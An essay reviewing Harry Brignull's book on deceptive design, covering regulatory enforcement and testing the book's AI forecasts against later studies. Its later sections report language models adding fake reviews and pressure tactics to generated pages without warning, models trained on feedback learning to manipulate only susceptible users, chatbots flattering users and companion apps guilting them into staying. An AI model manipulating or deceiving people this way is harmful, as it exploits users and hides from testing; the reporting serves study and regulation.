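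The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders in 2022 included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, attacked the FTC in January 2023. It called "dark patterns" an "alarmist term" that anti-technology activists had popularised to spread fear. It argued that accidental purchases are not in themselves illegal, and that the complaints against Epic were not based on a confusing purchase interface. Brignull replies that the first argument is true but wilfully misses the point. In response to the second, he quotes the FTC's description of a "counterintuitive, inconsistent, and confusing button configuration".

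Brignull is clearly right about the interface. He could have given a fuller answer on accidental purchases, because a company that knows about a million of them and keeps the money differs from one that makes an occasional mistake. His remarks about ITIF's funding explain why it might object but don't settle whether the term is alarmist.

Dickinson makes a more careful version of that objection. He cites a 2020 study that found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular apps but counted any interface that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user. That category is much wider than unlawful design, and readers can easily take the figure to mean that nearly every app breaks the law. Some enforcers don't find the term useful either. In Rossi and Parkin's *What I'm interested in is something that violates the law* (2026), an official at a consumer protection agency says that the mention of a dark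 pattern "doesn't mean anything to me". The word "alarmist" is unfair to the Fortnite case, but "dark pattern" does group unlawful designs with merely annoying ones, as does Brignull's own term, "deceptive pattern".

### Why enforcement is slow

In *Enforcement challenges*, Brignull blames slow enforcement partly on money and motivation. Politicians decide how much regulators can spend, and a government that wants to attract technology companies may not want a strict regulator. Critics have accused Ireland's data protection authority of being slow for this reason, though Brignull notes that it fined Meta €390 million in January 2023 and €1.2 billion that May. Laws based on general principles also take time to enforce, since lawyers have to argue the case against each new design from the beginning, and the burden of proof usually falls on the regulator or the person suing.

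His work as an expert witness shows what that burden involves. He invents a typical customer with a goal, such as buying a ticket to a match, then follows the steps this person would take and records every screen. He may have to repeat this on different devices, or many times if the customer's answers lead to different products. Companies often change their websites, so he also has to reconstruct old versions, but the Internet Archive can't capture pages behind a login. One of his cases began in 2019 and was still going in 2023.

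The defendant company has the best evidence, including its A/B tests, but hands over only what it must. When Brignull asked one defendant for data on traffic between two pages, he received a spreadsheet containing a single number. Another sent several megabytes of unreadable test data with no pictures of the designs it had compared.

The way law firms choose experts can bias this method, a weakness Brignull doesn't discuss. Firms first show him a few screenshots, and if he sees no deceptive pattern, they look for another expert or another case. The plaintiffs' expert in court is therefore always someone who saw a deceptive pattern in that first look. Tests on ordinary users would be a useful check, but researchers run them less often than expert reviews. In *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement*, Gunawan, Gray and colleagues (2025) count 36 studies that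 relied on expert review and 14 that used experiments, out of 79. They also describe expert review as labour-intensive and hard to scale.

### Can software do the work?

Brignull hopes that software will do some of the work of enforcement. Programs could search websites for suspicious code, collect complaints from social media, archive evidence and send warnings. His best example is noyb, which used an automated system in 2021 to send more than 500 draft complaints about cookie banners. He recognises that other deceptive patterns vary more and will be harder to handle automatically.

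Rossi and Parkin tested this hope by interviewing nine people who work in or alongside EU regulators. They found that regulators use software, especially to scan large numbers of websites and record what is on them. But finding suspicious designs is not the main bottleneck, because agencies can pursue only a few of the possible offenders they find. One official said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years".

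An automated scan can find the message "Only 2 items left", but someone has to check the company's stock records to learn whether it is true. Some companies also block visits from government internet addresses. When a case reaches court, the regulator has to explain exactly how it got its evidence, which is difficult if the evidence came from a language model.

The interviewees disagreed about these models. One was surprised that a model had found more possible dark patterns than the agency's staff, and thought many of its suggestions were worth pursuing. Others distrusted the output, and one tool had wrongly reported that information was missing. Language models have improved a great deal since the interviews in early 2025, so the complaints about accuracy may already be out of date. The shortage of people to bring cases is a separate problem, though automation could still help with related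 tasks, such as drafting letters to small businesses or checking whether a company has quietly restored an old design.

### Brignull's predictions and the record since 2023

Brignull predicted that the EU would take "a lot of enforcement action" and introduce more rules, and that the technology industry would then realise it had to change its designs. In the United States, he expected the FTC to keep up the pressure.

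The American prediction has held up well. In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over its Prime subscription, in a case much like that of the hypothetical video service. The complaint described a cancellation process with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, which Amazon staff had named "Iliad" after Homer's epic. TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* quotes internal documents in which Amazon employees called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world".

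On 17 September 2025 the judge rejected Amazon's request for a ruling in its favour without a trial (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). The judge also found that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking payment details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled on the second day of the jury trial. The terms were a $1 billion civil penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds (Alston & Bird, 2025), together about ten times the Epic settlement. Amazon maintained that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion*, 2025).

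The case also supports Brignull's complaint about delay. According to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025), campaigners had drawn attention to the designs more than four years earlier. The FTC (2026) was still announcing additional payments to customers in September 2026. Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that a revised order had by then raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200. The settlement equals about three weeks of Amazon's 2024 revenue from subscription services. Whether that is enough to deter a company depends on how much of the revenue came from people who never meant to subscribe. Because the jury never reached a verdict, the case did little to clarify what "simple" cancellation means.

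The FTC had tried to settle that question with its "click to cancel" rule of October 2024, which required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires for rules with large costs. The judges didn't reject the idea itself, but their decision left the agency to enforce ROSCA one company at a time.

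The European Commission did not issue its first fine under the DSA until 5 December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million. One of the three breaches was the deceptive design of X's blue "verified" tick. X sold the tick to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were, so other users could not rely on it to judge whether an account was genuine. In October 2025, the Commission had also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their forms for reporting illegal content. Neither case is about a purchase or a cookie banner, which is what one would expect from Article 25(2).

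Since April 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of global turnover. Previously it had to go to court. Brignull would probably welcome the change. The authority opened its first eight cases under the new powers in November 2025, on practices such as hidden fees and pressure selling.

Brignull correctly predicted more EU rules. In December 2023 the EU adopted the Data Act, which was still a proposal when he wrote. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the UCPD with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would ban deceptive and manipulative interfaces for all traders, not only platforms, which would close the gap left by Article 25(2). For subscriptions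 like the video service's, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that a free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepts, and that people could cancel online in a few clicks.

Brignull had asked whether the UCPD's blacklist would work better with faster updates and higher fines. The proposal includes both. The Commission could add deceptive designs to the list without new legislation, and could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in major cross-border cases. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power to update the list but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

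None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) had urged the Commission in March to "pause and reset" the plan and enforce existing law better. It pointed out that the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found the evidence insufficiently robust. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal leaves too much work to users. For example, adults would have to turn off addictive features themselves, and the Chilean cookie experiment suggests that most people would not change the setting.

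There is little sign so far that the industry has changed its designs the way Brignull expected. In early 2024, consumer agencies from 26 countries checked 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions and found at least one possible dark pattern on about 76% of them. This review came before the Amazon settlement and the fine against X, so it can't show whether either had any effect.

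## Reception of the book and the record of its AI forecasts

The term "dark pattern" and the website Brignull launched in 2010 are far better known than the book, which has had few formal reviews. A trade press review, MLex's *On the Shelf*, calls it a "fascinating, maddening guide".

Steve Krug, who wrote the usability classic *Don't Make Me Think*, calls *Deceptive Patterns* "a great book" that anyone who spends time online should read. His endorsement appears on Brignull's own page for the book, and much of it praises the campaigning that came before. On Goodreads, the book averaged 4.05 out of 5, but from only 64 ratings. Mark Leiser and the designer Cennydd Bowles, two of its best-informed readers, can't count as independent judges. On deceptive.design, Brignull thanks Leiser for helping with the law and Bowles for spending hours rewriting the trickier arguments with him.

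Teachers and officials can use Brignull's work without reading the book. Capel's University of Edinburgh lecture slides, *Dark Patterns*, take their definition and many of their examples from Brignull's website. Baumeister, Park and colleagues (2024) cite the website's "Hall of Shame" in *Patterns in the Dark*, a report to Australia's Data Standards Chair, but take their definition from EU law and build their own typology. The Norwegian Consumer Council has also cited Brignull, but its best-known report on the subject, *Deceived by Design*, came out in 2018, five years before the book.

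Researchers have cited the book for individual points. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues cite it for the idea that designers copy whatever works on successful sites. They classify designs using an ontology by Colin Gray and colleagues, which merges 11 earlier academic and regulatory lists.

The most direct challenge to Brignull's definition comes from people who work with him. Leiser and Santos (2024), in *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis*, examined about 118 regulatory decisions and concluded that regulators look too much at the user interface and too little at the system behind it. A website can show a fair cookie banner and then install cookies whatever the visitor clicks. Brignull's 2010 definition, which begins "a user interface", would not cover this. He largely accepts the point in his AI chapter, where he adopts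 their framework.

Rossi, Carli and colleagues, in *Who is vulnerable to deceptive design patterns?* (2024), object to explaining these designs by cognitive bias alone. People are also vulnerable because they are tired or poor, or because an employer makes them use a particular app, whereas clearer information and better education might be enough if bias were the whole problem. The criticism isn't aimed at Brignull and only partly applies to him, since he discusses people with little time or schooling and doubts that education is enough. *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions* (2024) reports that many researchers had proposed a link between cognitive biases and dark patterns but hardly any had studied it directly, which is a more basic problem for the book's psychology.

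### Interfaces written by AI

In Chapter 32, Brignull claims that tools that generate interfaces will reproduce the deceptive patterns in their training data, and that AI that optimises for clicks without supervision will arrive at such patterns by itself. He also says that AI systems will learn and exploit each person's weaknesses, and that AI-based manipulation will be the hardest kind to investigate. In 2023, he considered the interface generators "fairly basic".

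Krauß and colleagues tested the first claim by asking 20 people to build a page for a fictitious shoe shop with ChatGPT. Participants had to describe the goal and leave the design to the chatbot, so the researchers excluded anyone who asked for a specific button or told it to "force" customers to do something. Participants first asked for a product catalogue or a checkout with a newsletter sign-up, and six of the 20 resulting pages contained a deceptive pattern. After they had asked twice for changes that would increase sales or sign-ups, all 20 pages contained at least one deceptive pattern, with an average of five.

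The additions included invented customer reviews, countdown timers and pre-ticked sign-up boxes. ChatGPT gave no warning about any of them, and only four participants raised concerns. Some of the invented reviews might have been harmless placeholders in a prototype, but a small business could easily publish them.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, ran a much larger test in which four language models wrote 1,080 parts of shopping websites, such as search panels and cancellation forms. Trained designers checked each part. When the prompt stated no goal, 52.5% of the parts contained at least one deceptive design. Overall, deceptive designs appeared in every banner advertising deals and 82% of the membership cancellation forms, but only 6% of the search panels.

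These figures probably overstate the problem. The most common finding was a button colour chosen to encourage action, which accounted for 226 of about 1,060 instances. Farronato and colleagues' cookie-banner experiment suggests that such visual changes have little effect. Another 114 involved missing information, often a sign-up form with no privacy policy, though the information might have appeared elsewhere on a complete page. Other findings are harder to dismiss, such as registration windows with no close button and a cancellation form that only let the customer pause.

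Brignull expected AI tools to produce "variations of the same sorts of deceptive patterns" that people do, and the evidence for this is mixed. Social pressure, such as low-stock messages, made up 91% of the instances in Mathur and colleagues' crawl of shopping sites but 14% of those in the AI-written components. Part of the gap comes from the methods, since the crawl searched for text and would have missed most patterns that rely on colour. Brignull was right about the result, but his explanation remains untested because neither experiment traced the designs back to training data.

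He also wrote that the problem would persist "unless special efforts are made". In a second study, Chen and colleagues tried three such efforts on a smaller set of components. The share of components containing deceptive designs fell from 54.2% to 48.6% with an instruction to avoid them, to 45.8% with a definition of deception, and to 38.9% with a list of human values, such as privacy and informed consent. The differences were not statistically significant. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond better.

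Brignull's own example of an innocent prompt, "Cookie consent dialog that encourages opt-in", states what the business wants, so it is not really neutral. Both experiments suggest that such a prompt is far more likely to produce a deceptive design than one that only describes the page.

### Optimising without a human

Facebook and Google already let advertisers upload several versions of an advertisement, and the software picks the one that gets the most clicks. Brignull imagines an AI that also writes the copy, publishes the pages and keeps testing forever. He writes that deceptive patterns are "inevitable" without ethical or legal limits, because they usually win such tests.

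Chen and colleagues' results give this some support. When they told the models to follow nine business rules, such as maximising sales and minimising abandoned shopping carts, the share of components with a deceptive design rose from 52.5% to 68.3%, and the number of instances rose from 294 to 504. None of the rules mentioned deception. These results show how models respond to a commercial goal, but they don't show what models learn from success, because no customer clicked on the components.

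El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer by training language models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. Brignull predicted the direction of this change, but the increase in deception falls well short of "inevitable", and simulated customers may be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

The chapter mostly treats AI as something that builds or chooses pages, and has little on conversations in which the chatbot itself pressures the user. *DarkBench* (2025) tests chatbots for six kinds of behaviour, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and encouraging the user to form an attachment. On average, the 14 models tested showed such behaviour in 48% of the test conversations. This average is hard to compare with anything in the book because one of the six categories is harmful content, which is a different problem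 from deceptive design.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, are a clearer case. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or similar tactics. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as an ordinary goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the tactics made them more inclined to quit the app. A company that measured only time spent would probably keep using these tactics. One of the six apps used none of them, so they are avoidable.

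### Persuasion profiles

Brignull's third claim is about hypernudging, the legal scholar Karen Yeung's term for prompts that a system continuously tailors to each person using data about their behaviour. The system might detect that someone gives in to time pressure and show them more countdown timers. Brignull suggests it could also detect dyslexia and use trick wording, or detect difficulty with numbers and offer confusing bundles.

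Brignull's evidence comes from Maurits Kaptein, who studies "persuasion profiles". A profile estimates how strongly each of six principles influences a person, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the example Brignull reproduces, popularity scores about 0.7, scarcity about 0.6 and authority about −0.4. To persuade this customer, a shop would say that an item is selling fast and leave out any expert's recommendation, which would probably put the customer off.

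In Kaptein's snacking experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their susceptibility to persuasion and then tried to eat less between meals. They received text messages reminding them to log their snacks. The researchers varied the persuasive wording of the messages without telling them, and participants whose messages matched their profile cut down the most.

This shows that matching can work under favourable conditions. Participants answered questions about themselves, whereas hypernudging has to infer the answers from behaviour. The messages also encouraged people to do something they were already trying to do. The experiment does not test persuading customers to act against their own interests, which may be harder.

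Brignull also says that Cambridge Analytica influenced the result of the Brexit referendum with personalised messages. The UK's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the company had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries.

Newer experiments give conflicting results on how much personalisation adds to persuasion. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than humans in 64% of the debates where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation added less than one percentage point, much less than training a model to persuade. Both experiments measured opinions, not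 purchases, and neither involved looking for a person's psychological weak spots.

Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn positive feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users while behaving normally with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Although the study used only simulated users, it is the best support for Brignull's third claim. It also shows that testing a system on a handful of typical users could miss this kind of manipulation.

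As Rossi and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban might cover the dyslexia example but probably not susceptibility to time pressure, because the final text dropped the reference to personality traits that the European Parliament had approved in June 2023. A separate ban on manipulative techniques is broader but also requires significant harm, and an unwanted €10 subscription may not meet that threshold.

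### Five levels of visibility

For his last claim, Brignull expands a scale by Leiser and Santos, who divide deceptive designs into "visible", "darker" and "darkest". His version has five levels:

1. Self-evident patterns, such as nagging and shaming, which anyone can see.
2. Hidden patterns in the interface, such as sneaking, which an investigator can find by studying the pages.
3. Multistep logic, such as a questionnaire that steers people to different offers. An investigator can run through it repeatedly and draw a flow chart.
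4. Complex algorithms, such as traditional recommendation systems. Outsiders can't work out the rules without the source code, but the same input always gives the same result, so the company can explain it.
5. AI-based patterns, where the same input can give different results and even the developers may not know why.

Leiser and Santos stress that their scale measures how easy a pattern is to detect, not how much harm it does. They judge that the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and the UCPD deal adequately with the first two tiers but not with the "darkest". Leiser's book *Dark patterns, deceptive design, and the law* (2025) develops the same concern and, according to the publisher's description on AbeBooks, also covers the United States, Brazil and India. Brignull's later research has stayed closer to the first tiers. The latest work listed on the Mozilla Foundation's *Harry Brignull* page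 is a 2024 report on how Microsoft's designs undermine people's choice of browser.

The boundary between the fourth and fifth levels is less sharp than Brignull suggests, since many recommendation systems retrain constantly and deliberately include some randomness. More seriously, his scale combines whether anyone can see the trick with whether anyone can explain the system that produced it. A companion app that makes a user feel guilty for leaving belongs on the fifth level because of the system behind it, but on the first judging by its effect, since the user can read the message.

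An investigator can say goodbye to such an app a thousand times and count the replies that use guilt. A regulator doesn't have to prove intent, so it could build a case on that count without explaining how the model works. Brignull's claim is much stronger for personalised systems. If each customer sees a different page, an investigator needs records from many real customers to discover that the pages differ, and then has to work out whether they differ according to each customer's weaknesses.

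Brignull wanted software to help with such investigations, but *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) describes audits as still "largely manual". AI agents that use websites on their own could do some of the repetitive work. They may need supervision, though, because *SusBench* (2025) found that they, much like people, tend to fall for preselected options, trick wording and hidden information.
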